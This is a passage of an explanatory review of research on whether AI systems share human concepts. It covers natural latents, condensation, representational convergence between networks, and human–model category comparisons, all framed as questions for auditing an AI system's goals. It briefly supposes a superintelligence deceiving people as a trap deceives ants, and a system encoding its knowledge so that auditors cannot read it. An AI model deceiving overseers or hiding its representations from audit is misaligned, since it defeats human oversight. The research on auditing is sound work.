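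Readers of the post disagreed about how much the example matters. One replied that Alice and Bob live in very different worlds, and that an AI system's training data and a person's experience probably don't differ that much. Another pointed out that a single decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up their subject, so a good theory should allow small updates to change concepts a lot. If that is right, a system only one discovery ahead of its overseers could describe part of the world using concepts they don't have.

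People might be able to learn the concepts that an AI system has and they lack. A natural latent is redundant, so anyone with access to either part of the evidence could in principle work it out. Wentworth compares this to people who have never seen snow. They lack the concept, but they would recognise snow as a distinct thing as soon as they arrived somewhere snowy. He expects most of an AI system's unfamiliar concepts to be like this, at least until systems have enough computing power to use abstractions too large to fit in a human brain.

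### Objections to the mathematics

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner examined an earlier version of the theory in 2023 and wrote out full proofs of two of its theorems. One of their objections was that the theory describes what information a system has but not how the system encodes it. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A system that stored only the scrambled output of such a function would still have complete information about the input, in the information-theoretic sense. So even if an AI system's latents determine the overseers' concept of a human, finding that concept in an audit could be as hard as breaking a cipher.

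Wentworth agreed, and said that encoding had become his main research topic. He had made a similar point in the AXRP interview: a system could behave optimally while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting it on the way out. He expects training to favour more orderly structure because it selects for strategies that still work when the data change a little. The 2025 theorems don't include this expectation, and they too leave out how much computation is needed.

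Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the results depend on how someone divides the world into variables. Imagine two particles on a line that are always on the same side of a certain point. Each particle's position reveals which side the other is on, so the positions contain redundant information. A physicist could equally describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in that description the redundancy can disappear.

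Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours one way of dividing things up, because objects interact directly only with what is near them, and a sensible description doesn't mix the states of distant regions. His critics were not convinced, since the centre of mass does combine the states of distant regions and is still reasonable to track. Wentworth and Lorell now assume that Alice and Bob can agree on some way to split what they observe into X₁ and X₂. This is a substantial assumption for a person and an AI system with different senses.

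Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shared Wentworth's aim but was disappointed by the mathematics. He explained the appeal with the example of a box of gas with numbered molecules. An observer with perfect knowledge and unlimited computing power could predict the speed of molecule 57 after a long time by simulating the whole box. Anyone with much less than that, whether a person or a superintelligence, can do no better than a standard probability distribution that depends on the energy of the gas, and so needs the concept of energy or something equivalent. Soares hoped that the concepts "tree" and "window" might be indispensable in a similar but weaker sense.

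The theorem he studied applied only to an infinite collection of variables, but the world contains a finite number of windows. Chan, Lang and Jenner criticized the telephone theorem for much the same reason. The speed of a spinning gear matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy, so a theory of infinite distances discards the concepts people use. Wentworth accepted this criticism. The later theorems largely answer it, because they need only two observables and give explicit error bounds.

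Another of Soares's objections still stands. He pointed out that another of Wentworth's theorems assumed that a small summary of the data exists, when the hard part was explaining why small summaries are so common. Wentworth conceded that this was a large gap. He and Lorell have since stated the conditions under which an exact natural latent exists, but their examples are gases, dice and coins, and they have not shown that "window" or "human" meets those conditions. Soares also suspected that any definition loose enough to include windows would also include a huge number of other abstractions. A mind's design, training and objectives would then determine which ones it used, and an AI system could have thousands of natural concepts that people never had reason to form.

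Experiments could settle some of this, but few have tested the theory itself. Wentworth mentioned some simple checks on networks that read handwritten digits, and other researchers have measured convergence between networks without using his mathematics. The field is also tiny, with the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers, according to *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research.

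### From gases to honesty

Even if the mathematics is sound, it may not cover the concepts that matter most. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), a post by someone learning the theory, complains that Wentworth and Lorell keep returning to gases, dogs, teacups, coins and trees. They rarely discuss friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness, the kind of concepts that people who worry about AI goals often have in mind. The post proposes a standard list of examples for testing each new piece of the theory. The list runs from balls, oranges and a volume of gas, through dogs in general and one dog called Fido, to monogamy and consciousness.

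For the later items, the calculation is hard even to begin, because it is unclear what X₁ and X₂ should be. For temperature, they are two chunks of gas. For monogamy, they might be the behaviour of two couples, the behaviour of one couple at two different times, or what people in two cultures say about marriage. Each choice could give a different latent, or none. Until someone works through such a case, the theorems give no particular reason to expect an AI system's model to contain the concept.

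Readers of the post suggested further difficult cases. One asked whether honesty would make sense to a superintelligence. An ant trap deceives ants into carrying poison home, but few people would call the person who set it dishonest, apparently because people don't regard ants as partners in communication. A superintelligence might regard people the same way. Others compared an ambush in wartime, which many people would hesitate to call dishonest, with a false surrender, which most would condemn. One of them argued that "dishonest" already includes a judgment that the behaviour is bad. If so, a system could predict every lie people tell and still disagree with them about which acts are dishonest.

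Chairs may be a difficult case too, even though they are solid objects. A reader noted that stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats have little in common physically except that one person can sit on them, and that use depends on the human body. An AI system that predicts human behaviour would have good reason to learn this category, but one that studied only the furniture might not. The post itself argues that different minds will have different concepts, depending on their senses, experience and goals, but that some concepts may be so useful that nearly every mind acquires them.

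### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat has developed a different theory of shared concepts, called condensation. It covers a whole system of concepts, from the most general to the most specific, while Wentworth and Lorell look for a single variable that connects several observations. Abram Demski (2025) explains the theory in *Condensation* by imagining an information desk.

Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerks keep the answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged for any of them. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that clerks fetch as little text as possible. Suppose questions about fluid mechanics and questions about population growth both require differential equations. If each subject's notebook explained the equations, a clerk answering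 questions on both subjects would fetch the explanation twice. A separate notebook on differential equations, tagged for both subjects, avoids the repetition.

In the mathematical version, the answers are the given variables and the notebooks are latent variables. The information used to answer a set of questions is the total in all the latents that contribute to any of the answers, not counting what the more general latents already supply. This total can never be less than the information in the answers. A condensation is perfect if the two amounts are equal for every set of questions.

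This requirement is much stricter than that of ordinary compression, where only total length counts. *Condensation & Relevance* (2026), Demski's follow-up post, describes compression as mashing all the information together and condensation as sorting it into separate droplets, so that a few droplets are enough to answer a typical question. A droplet that can be examined on its own is far more useful to an auditor than a fragment of a compressed file.

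*A Summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) illustrates the difference with 36 points on a plane, which fall into four clusters that form two groups. One model predicts each point from all the points before it. This model is perfectly efficient for a question about all 36 points, but very wasteful for most smaller sets, because answering a question about a late point means retrieving all the earlier ones. Another model has separate latents for the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster and the shape that all the clusters share. It is close to perfectly efficient for most sets of points, but not completely, because a single point gives only a rough idea of where its cluster's centre is.

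Eisenstat proved that if two people each condense the same variables perfectly, any concept in one system, together with the more general concepts above it, determines its counterpart in the other, and vice versa. A further theorem gives a weaker match for imperfect condensations, in which information may have leaked into neighbouring concepts. Wentworth and Lorell's result that two natural latents determine each other is a special case, with one shared notebook at the top and one private notebook for each question.

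Eisenstat's theorem gives a correspondence in both directions, as an auditor would want, but it requires more of the AI system than Wentworth and Lorell's does. Their theorem requires only one side's concept to be natural, and the other side can use any latent that mediates. Eisenstat's requires both sides to organise their knowledge efficiently for retrieval, and nobody has shown that training produces systems that do this. Demski suggests that researchers could try to condense a network's activations into more readable features, or design new kinds of network that condense information from the start.

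Demski also describes several limits of condensation. Some data have no perfect condensation, or even a good approximation to one. Take two fair coin flips and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of these variables are unrelated, so they have no common information to put in a shared notebook, yet together they determine the third. Three separate notebooks would hold three bits, although two bits are enough to determine all three variables. Condensation also ignores how much computation is needed, so Chan, Lang and Jenner's objection about encoding applies to it. Eisenstat's results depend on the rule that clerks fetch every notebook with a matching tag, which seems artificial to Demski as a model of thought.

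Eisenstat and Wentworth differ over what makes concepts shared. Demski says Eisenstat finds Wentworth's approach too objective, because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world, and prefers to explain what different agents have in common without assuming this. Demski notes that the mathematics doesn't yet reflect this difference, since Eisenstat's conditions also give a single correct set of latents, up to relabelling.

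A sceptical reader asked Demski why condensation should help with interpretability, since different AI systems may organise information differently and the relevant facts may be too hard for people to prove. Demski answered that the theorem is some evidence that different minds will organise the same problem in similar ways, because it proves that they must under certain conditions. The reader was still pessimistic about mathematical theories of alignment in general, which in their experience tend to rest on questionable assumptions and don't address the amount of computation required.

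## Do neural networks converge on the same representations?

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained networks to represent the same inputs in similar ways. Researchers can measure it without first settling the theory, by giving two networks the same inputs and comparing their internal activity. Strong convergence would give some support to the natural abstraction hypothesis, and it might let an auditor reuse what researchers learned from one network when examining the next. If even networks trained on similar material had little in common, there would be little reason to expect an AI system to share concepts with a person.

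### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Much of the current debate goes back to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data, for different tasks, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on a wall. In the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a network trained on enough of either ends up with a model of the reality that produced them.

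Some older evidence comes from stitching, which joins the first layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained connection. Lenc and Vedaldi stitched two vision networks together in 2015, and the combined network still performed well. Huh and colleagues later compared 78 vision models. Those that could solve more tasks had very similar representations, while the weaker models' representations varied more.

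They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the images' captions. Better language models tended to match the vision models more closely, although neither kind had been trained to match the other.

Comparing two networks takes some care. Each one represents an input as a list of numbers, but the lists may differ in length, and the 57th number in one has nothing to do with the 57th in the other. Huh and colleagues therefore compared which inputs each network treats as similar. Their measure, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, takes each input in turn, finds its *k* closest neighbours in each network, and counts how many neighbours the two lists share:

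overlap = average over all inputs of (number of shared neighbours) / *k*

Suppose a vision model processes photographs of a dog, a wolf, a cat, a bone and a lorry, and a language model processes their captions. With *k* set to 2, we compare each item's two closest neighbours in the two models. The dog's are the wolf and the cat in the vision model, but the cat and the bone in the language model, because dogs and bones often appear in the same sentences. The lists share one neighbour out of two, so the dog scores 0.5. The overlap between the networks is the average score of all five items.

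Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs of images and captions and set *k* to 10. The highest overlap between a vision model and a language model was about 0.16 out of 1. On average, an image and its caption shared between one and two of their ten neighbours, whereas two unrelated networks would share about 0.1. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means good agreement plus noise, or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

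### How size inflates the scores

Larger networks can look more alike simply because they are larger. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, traced this to width (the number of units in each layer) and depth (the number of layers).

Width matters most for measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares the two networks' complete tables of similarities between inputs, so it depends on how similar every pair is as well as on which pairs are closest. If the two networks' activations are independent random noise, their expected CKA is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*), where *d* is the number of units in each network and *n* is the number of inputs. Over 1,024 inputs, two such unrelated networks would score about 0.5 with 1,024 units each and about 0.8 with 4,096. Neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem because its chance level is *k*/(*n*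 − 1) at any width.

Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 40-layer networks give 1,600, so the deeper pair is more likely to produce a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions. The images then have random captions, and any remaining agreement comes from chance. They repeat the whole procedure on many shuffled versions, including the search for the best pair of layers, and find the score τ that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. That score becomes the new zero:

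calibrated score = (raw score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the raw score is below τ

A raw score of 0.6 shrinks to 0.2 if shuffled captions often reach 0.5, but stays at 0.58 if they reach only 0.05.

The correction removed much of the CKA evidence for convergence. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlations for other measures of overall geometry fell similarly, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The networks had similar sets of neighbouring inputs, but a further test limited to short distances found no match in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues proposed a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

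*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. Separating the two required a global measure that ignores distances, so the paper used the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. For 1,024 inputs the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both networks' trees.

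After calibration, all 204 pairs of models agreed on more links than chance would explain, and agreement generally rose with model size. You et al. concluded that convergence on relations extends beyond local neighbourhoods. But much of the tree is itself local. It always includes the link between each input and its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the total. This may partly explain the 0.968 correlation between the tree scores and the neighbour scores.

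You et al. then gave shared links less weight if their lengths differed between the two networks. A parameter sets how closely the lengths must match.

| Strictness of the distance requirement | Weight of a shared link if its lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score that remains | Tree score that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Weak (1) | 0.91 | 86% | 83% |
| Moderate (0.1) | 0.39 | 39% | 35% |
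| Strict (0.01) | under 0.0001 | 6% | 5.5% |

Scores are bound to fall as the requirement gets stricter, but the advantage of larger models also shrank, at both scales, which is more informative. So the two groups agree on the main point, that better networks increasingly agree about which things are similar, but agree much less about how similar they are.

### Coarse and fine agreement

Whether neighbours match also depends on how many candidates there are. With only 1,024 images, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle, and two networks can agree because the collection contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) increased the collection to 15 million, and the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large collection, the two models can pick different neighbours that are both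 sensible. For example, the vision model might pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of this fall to the measure. If *k* stays at 10 while the collection grows, the measure compares ever closer neighbours. The overlap stays stable if *k* grows in proportion to the collection. But Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement between pairs of models trained on the same kind of data held up as the collection grew, so a larger collection doesn't necessarily lower the score if two networks agree on the details. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the inside of each category differently.

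They also found that the link between a language model's ability and its match with vision models weakens for recent models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that this link depends heavily on the quality of the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and overlap was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions that people wrote for the purpose. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. A science test gave a similar result, but scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with overlap.

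With good captions, the overlap between separately trained vision and language models exceeded 0.3, which is higher than for CLIP, whose developers trained its image and text halves to match. Two models of the same kind reach about 0.5. The agreement between vision and language seems to occupy a small part of each network, since about 100 dimensions captured most of it, out of 1,536 to 5,120 in the language models.

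These results restore the trend for newer models, but Herbst and colleagues still used 1,024 items at a time, so the results don't show agreement on the fine detail an auditor needs. In the example of a system that works to keep at least one human alive, the system's concept of a human clearly separates humans from lorries, but it may not separate them from mannequins and digital imitations, which lie close to humans in any sensible arrangement.

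### Untrained networks can look alike too

Untrained networks provide another baseline, besides shuffled captions. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, then compared untrained versions of the same models, with random parameters. The untrained versions had an average similarity (CKA) of 0.864, against 0.612 for the trained ones. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from architecture, and that training makes networks less similar.

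These are raw scores, and network width inflates CKA when it is computed over only 800 inputs. But neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435), and chance would produce less than 0.01. The untrained models' representations must therefore be similar in some real way. One likely explanation is that they preserve crude similarities in the text, such as shared words, as any network with a similar design would.

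Shuffling can't correct for this, because it destroys crude similarities along with meaningful ones. A high calibrated score between two language models means they respond to the same inputs in related ways, but they might do so without having learned anything. The problem should be smaller for a vision model and a language model, since pixels and words have few crude similarities.

Usama and Chang also found that models' representations were more alike earlier in processing than later. They divided each model at the layer where a probe could first tell whether the model's answer would be correct. Average CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. Pairs of models that gave different answers to a problem had slightly more similar representations than pairs that gave the same answer. If the drop in similarity after that layer also occurs in larger systems, what researchers learn about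 how one network reads its input may carry over to others better than what they learn about how it decides, which is what mostly interests an auditor looking for a goal.

Models may also share information that they barely use. A probe trained to predict when one model answers correctly was 66% accurate on other models, only slightly better than the roughly 63% from always guessing the more common outcome. When Usama and Chang deleted the directions that the probe relied on, between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers changed, depending on which problems they included. This is weak evidence that the models barely use the shared information, because the probe had found so little of it.

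### Why a similarity score doesn't identify a concept

A disagreement about a concept that matters a great deal to an audit may hardly affect even a perfect measure of overall similarity. Suppose that 10 of 1,024 test images show digital imitations of people, and that one network places them among humans while the other places them among computer programs. If the networks disagree about every neighbour of those ten images and agree about everything else, their overlap is still about 0.99.

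The score also doesn't measure where a concept's boundary lies. Two networks could arrange people, mannequins and statues in the same order of similarity, while the planner in one counts mannequins as human and the planner in the other counts only people. A high score also doesn't mean that the networks' individual units correspond, because rotating a network's whole representation space changes what each unit responds to but leaves all the distances the same.

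A low score can also mislead. Two networks might have the same concept of a human but differ in most of their other concepts. Their overall score would then be low, even though the one concept the auditor cares about matches.

Landau and Keren (2026) make a more general objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, drawing on a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an animal's brain enters a certain state whenever the animal sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might stand for dogs and be mistaken about the horse, or it might stand for dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light and be correct both times. A list of what triggers the state fits both interpretations. Comparing two brains doesn't settle which is right, because the state could have the same triggers in both.

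The system in the running example raises the same puzzle. If its concept becomes active for a digital imitation, the concept might cover imitations, or the system might have mistaken the imitation for a person. The goal is wrong in the first case, but in the second it may be fine, and better information would correct the behaviour. Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the system uses the state, including how the state contributes to success and failure at a task. For example, an auditor could give the system proof that the imitation is software and see whether the planner stops protecting it.

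### Matching single features

In 2023, Dravid and colleagues found "Rosetta neurons", single units that respond to the same pattern in vision models with different designs and training. *Universality* (Yao and Feucht, 2024) contrasts these with similarity between whole representation spaces. Matching units would suit an auditor, who could examine each one on its own. But finding some shared units doesn't show what proportion of a network's concepts have counterparts in other networks, or whether the concept in a goal slot would be among them.

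Many concepts have no dedicated unit, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to find features. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, trained sparse autoencoders on a range of models and compared the resulting features. These features often matched more closely between vision and language models than the original activations did. One would expect this if the networks share a set of attributes but combine them differently.

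Bangachev and colleagues turn this idea into a formula. A network's representation of an input X is

f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + η

Z is a list of zeros and ones that records which attributes X has, and it is the same for every network. M lists the weight that a particular network puts on each attribute, and ⊙ means multiplying M and Z item by item. A is the network's own dictionary of directions, one per attribute, and η is noise.

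The formula could explain the pattern that Gröger and colleagues found. Suppose a dog and a cat share the attributes "animal", "furry" and "kept as a pet", and a lorry has none of them. One network may give "furry" a large weight and another a small one. Both will place the dog nearer to the cat than to the lorry, but the distances will differ. Bangachev and colleagues prove a version of this, in which two inputs are close whenever they share enough attributes, provided the noise is low and the directions in the dictionary are nearly at right angles.

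Noise should be greater for things that appear rarely in a network's training data. Bangachev and colleagues tested this on English words and found that language models and text-embedding models represented common words more similarly than rare ones. The differences were roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as statistical theory predicts for errors that come from small samples. A word that is a hundred times rarer would have about ten times as much noise. This is a bad sign for audits, because the odd cases that decide whether a goal is safe are often rare in training data, and some will be absent from it.

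The study compares whole dictionaries. It measures whether inputs that are neighbours according to one network's features are also neighbours according to the other's, so it doesn't match the "human" entry in one dictionary to an entry in the other. To match individual entries, researchers could run both networks on the same inputs and find the pair whose activity rises and falls together most closely. They would then have to test the pair on inputs that almost fit the concept, and change each feature to see whether the two affect behaviour in the same way.

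Another approach is to translate one network's representations into another's without paired examples. Normally a researcher needs a set of inputs that both networks have processed. Without one, the only guide is the shape of the two clouds of points that the representations form. If a method can still find the right translation, the shapes must have a lot in common. Koepke and colleagues cite two such methods from 2025, one by Jha and colleagues for translating between embedding spaces and one by Schnaus and colleagues for matching images with text. The first relies on the constraint that a point translated into the other space and back should end up where it started.

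A round trip can miss errors, since a translation that swaps two concepts on the way out could swap them back on the return. Koepke and colleagues also object that the known successes come from restricted settings and don't scale to realistic collections of images and text. Schnaus and colleagues, for instance, used two standard collections with 100 categories each. Matching 100 broad categories is compatible with the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues found.

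### The dispute over causes

The reason networks agree matters as much to an auditor as the degree of agreement. If the world forces capable systems towards certain concepts, they should still agree when they learn from quite different sources. If the agreement comes from shared training data or similar designs, it could disappear when developers change either one.

Huh and colleagues think the world is the more likely cause of convergence, and describe three pressures that could produce it. Few representations are good enough for many different tasks, so the more tasks a network can do, the fewer representations it could have. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Training also tends to produce simple solutions, which narrows the possibilities further.

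They also give a mathematical argument. Consider a network that learns to tell things that occur close together in time from things paired at random. Under ideal conditions, the similarity it assigns to *a* and *b* becomes, up to a constant,

K(*a*, *b*) = log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*)) ]

The similarity between two things here is the logarithm of how many times as often they occur together as chance predicts. If cups and saucers occur together ten times as often as chance predicts, their similarity is log 10. If every event in the world produced exactly one image and one description, cups and saucers would occur together equally often in the images and the descriptions, so a vision network and a language network would learn the same similarities.

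Real images and sentences don't correspond one to one. A photograph can't express "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example Huh and colleagues use, and a sentence can't fully describe a solar eclipse. Huh and colleagues accept that their argument strictly holds only in their idealised world. They suggest that outside it, the amount of information two sources share limits how closely networks can agree.

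Other critics accept the evidence but object to the interpretation. *Reality and Practice* points out that the mathematics yields only a statistic about which things occur together in the data, and that a Platonic reality is an addition to it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that such a statistic isn't itself a representation, so representations can't be converging on it. The important point for an audit is that the formula works equally well whatever made cups and saucers occur together, whether physics or photographers' habits.

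The main rival explanation is that current networks agree because they have learned the same human picture of the world. People chose what to photograph and how to frame it, and they wrote the text with their own categories and interests. A vision model that learns from photographs of cars and a language model that learns from writing about cars both depend on what people notice about cars. Most of the networks in these studies also have similar designs, with similar biases toward simple solutions. On this view, a system trained on something else could form quite different concepts. Huh and colleagues concede part of this, noting that researchers often try to make AI systems reason as people do and build what existing hardware runs well.

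The rival explanation could still support some audits, because it gives a good reason to expect systems trained on human data to have human concepts. Researchers can test this more directly by comparing those systems with people. But the reason would be weaker for systems that learned mainly from simulations, scientific instruments or their own experiments.

Scientific models offer some evidence from outside human culture. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins. The models differed in design, training task and the format used to describe matter, and the better ones had more similar representations. This similarity is harder to attribute to human habits, such as how people frame photographs, although people did choose which molecules to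 study and how to describe them. On structures far from their training data, however, most models collapsed to representations that contained little information, which counts against the idea that they had learned the structure of the physical world.

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict what will happen next in five simulated environments, including a maze and a pile of granular material. Each network received its visual input from a different existing vision model. In many cases, the predictors started training less alike than the vision models were, then became more alike as they learned. Learning to predict the same environment therefore seems to create some agreement by itself.

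One predictor remained different from the others throughout. It used ResNet, an older design, while the others used vision models based on the transformer, the design behind most current AI systems. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that architecture limits convergence. But the ResNet version also performed much worse, succeeding in 26% of attempts at a pushing task, compared with 68% to 90% for the rest. Weak networks tend to be less similar to any other network, so a ResNet version that performed well would be a better test.

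There is some theoretical reason, with qualifications, to think that systems that predict the same thing develop the same structure. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies abstract machines that take in actions and predict observations. Machines with different structures can make identical predictions. For example, a machine needs only two internal states to output 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, but another could do the same with four. Cifuentes proves that, in general, machines with the same behaviour may not map onto one another, even approximately. However, the smallest versions of machines built from linear operations do. If two of these make nearly the same predictions, each maps onto a common machine with an error proportional to the difference in their predictions.

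The result would apply to a trained network only if the network contained a machine of this kind in nearly its smallest form. Cifuentes suspects that networks tend towards the linear kind, but knows of no experiment that has found one. The theorem also takes the predictions as given, so it would apply to two networks that predict human writing equally well just as it would to two that predict the weather. It therefore can't show whether the world or human data causes networks to converge.

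An experiment could settle the question by varying the data and the architecture separately. Researchers could train one group of networks on captioned photographs of streets and another on unlabelled recordings from robots that wandered the same streets at random, with no one aiming the cameras. Each group would include several architectures. The researchers would then show every network the same new scenes, measure neighbour overlap, calibrate it by shuffling, and compare it with the overlap between untrained versions of the networks.

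If the structure of the world causes convergence, overlap between the two groups should rise as the networks improve, until it is close to the overlap within each group. If human-made data is the cause, the overlap between groups should level off well below that. If architecture matters most, two networks with the same design should overlap more than two trained on the same data. The streets would still be full of things people made, so a second version might use forests or the sea floor.

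Measuring overall overlap would not be enough, for the reasons that apply to any whole-space score. The researchers would also need to check whether the robot-trained networks had particular features, such as one for "human" that covered pedestrians and cyclists but not mannequins in shop windows. If those networks differed in what they counted as human, agreement among today's language models would be weak evidence of what a system that learned mostly from its own sensors would count as human.

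## Do AI systems form the same concepts as people?

Networks can agree with one another and still differ from people. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 language models to name one member of a category, such as "a fruit", and compared their answers with lists that psychologists had collected from people. In the 14 categories with complete human data, the models gave their most common answer 75% of the time, while people gave theirs only 34% of the time. The two groups had the same most common answer in just five categories. When asked for a fruit, 14% of people named orange first, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were orange.

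Even so, 92% of the models' votes went to an answer that at least one person had also given. Models and people may have much the same category of fruit and differ only in which fruit they name first. An auditor cares more about what a concept includes, which other tasks measure better.

### Finding the odd one out

In one common task, psychologists show people three pictures and ask which object is least like the other two. The largest collection of these judgments, THINGS, contains 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about 1,854 objects, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). Researchers can give a vision network the same task by computing its representation of each picture, finding the two that are closest together, and counting the third as its choice. Random guessing would match people's answers a third of the time.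 People disagree so often that even the best possible model would match them only about 67% of the time.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that how well a vision network matched people depended much more on its training data and objective than on its size and architecture, which had almost no effect. The networks represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects. A linear transformation fitted to people's answers in one dataset also improved the match on two others. The networks probably already contained much of the relevant information but weighted it differently than people do, as in Bangachev and colleagues' formula.

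People and vision networks seem to differ consistently in how much weight they give to different properties of an object. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) compared the properties behind their judgments and found that people relied mainly on what an object is, whereas the networks relied more on how it looks.

Du and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from AI models, as many as THINGS has from people. They summarised the answers with 66 dimensions, most of which people could interpret. The Chinese news agency Xinhua (2025) reported that models that handle both images and text chose more like people than the other models did.

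*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, by some of the same researchers as the 2022 study, shows where vision models and people disagree. The researchers adjusted one vision model to imitate the THINGS judgments, used it to label a much larger set of picture triplets, and trained other vision models on those labels. They then collected three kinds of new human judgments to test the results.

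| Which pictures people compared | Match before adjustment | Match after adjustment | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects from broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Objects within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Objects on either side of a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The adjusted models can score higher than people because the researchers compared each model with the majority answer, and individuals often disagree with the majority.

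Even before the adjustment, most models were good at telling which objects belonged to the same category. They were much worse at relating one category to another, and the weakest did little better than chance. One model placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but placed them near other animals after the adjustment. So an auditor might find an ordinary concept of a lizard in a vision network that has nothing like the ordinary concept of an animal. Two versions of Google's Gemini, since superseded, did about as well as the better unadjusted vision models, or slightly better.

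### Category members, likely and unlikely

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) looked for human categories inside more than 40 language models. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s. They clustered each model's representations of the items without using the human categories, then scored how well the clusters matched those categories, where 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect match. At each model's best layer, the average score was about 0.55. BERT-large scored 0.60, higher than some models a hundred times its size.

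The models matched people less well on typicality, which is how good an example of a category something is. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. If a model's representations had the same structure, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. But distance between word representations is a crude measure, and a model that scores badly on it might still rate robins as more typical birds than penguins if asked.

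Shani and colleagues also asked how efficiently people and models group things. They scored each way of grouping the items by

*L* = *I*(*X*; *C*) + β × (average squared distance of an item from the centre of its group)

where a lower score is better. The first term is the number of bits that an item's group gives about which item it is. Sixteen animals in four equal groups would score two bits, because knowing the group cuts sixteen possibilities to four. Fewer, larger groups lower this term but usually raise the second, since their members have less in common. The weight β sets the balance between the two.

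The models' clusters scored better than human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models tend towards compact statistical summaries, while people keep less efficient categories that are richer in meaning. But the comparison is biased towards the models, because the formula measures distance in a model's own representation space, and the clustering method, k-means, picks groups that make those distances small. People's categories would look inefficient on this test even if people had good reasons for them.

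The difference seems smaller for colour words. *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* reports that larger models trained to follow instructions named colours more like English speakers do. In a second experiment, models repeatedly learned and passed on initially random, invented colour vocabularies. The vocabularies became more efficient, as they do when people pass them on. So people also favour efficient categories in at least one domain, and larger models can match them better.

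Agreement on everyday objects isn't uniform either. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) compared people and models on 187 concrete Italian words, using tasks such as listing examples of a category and judging how typical they are. Overall agreement was low and varied widely between subject areas.

Most of these tests use sensible examples, which a language model has probably seen described many times. *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members* (Rane, Lake and Griffiths, 2026) also includes questions that hardly anyone would write down, such as whether an olive is a vehicle. Its items come from a study by the psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis, whose lists run from "car" to "elevator" for vehicles and from "orange" to "olive" for fruit. Rane and colleagues asked people and AI systems about each item's own category and about categories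 where it didn't belong.

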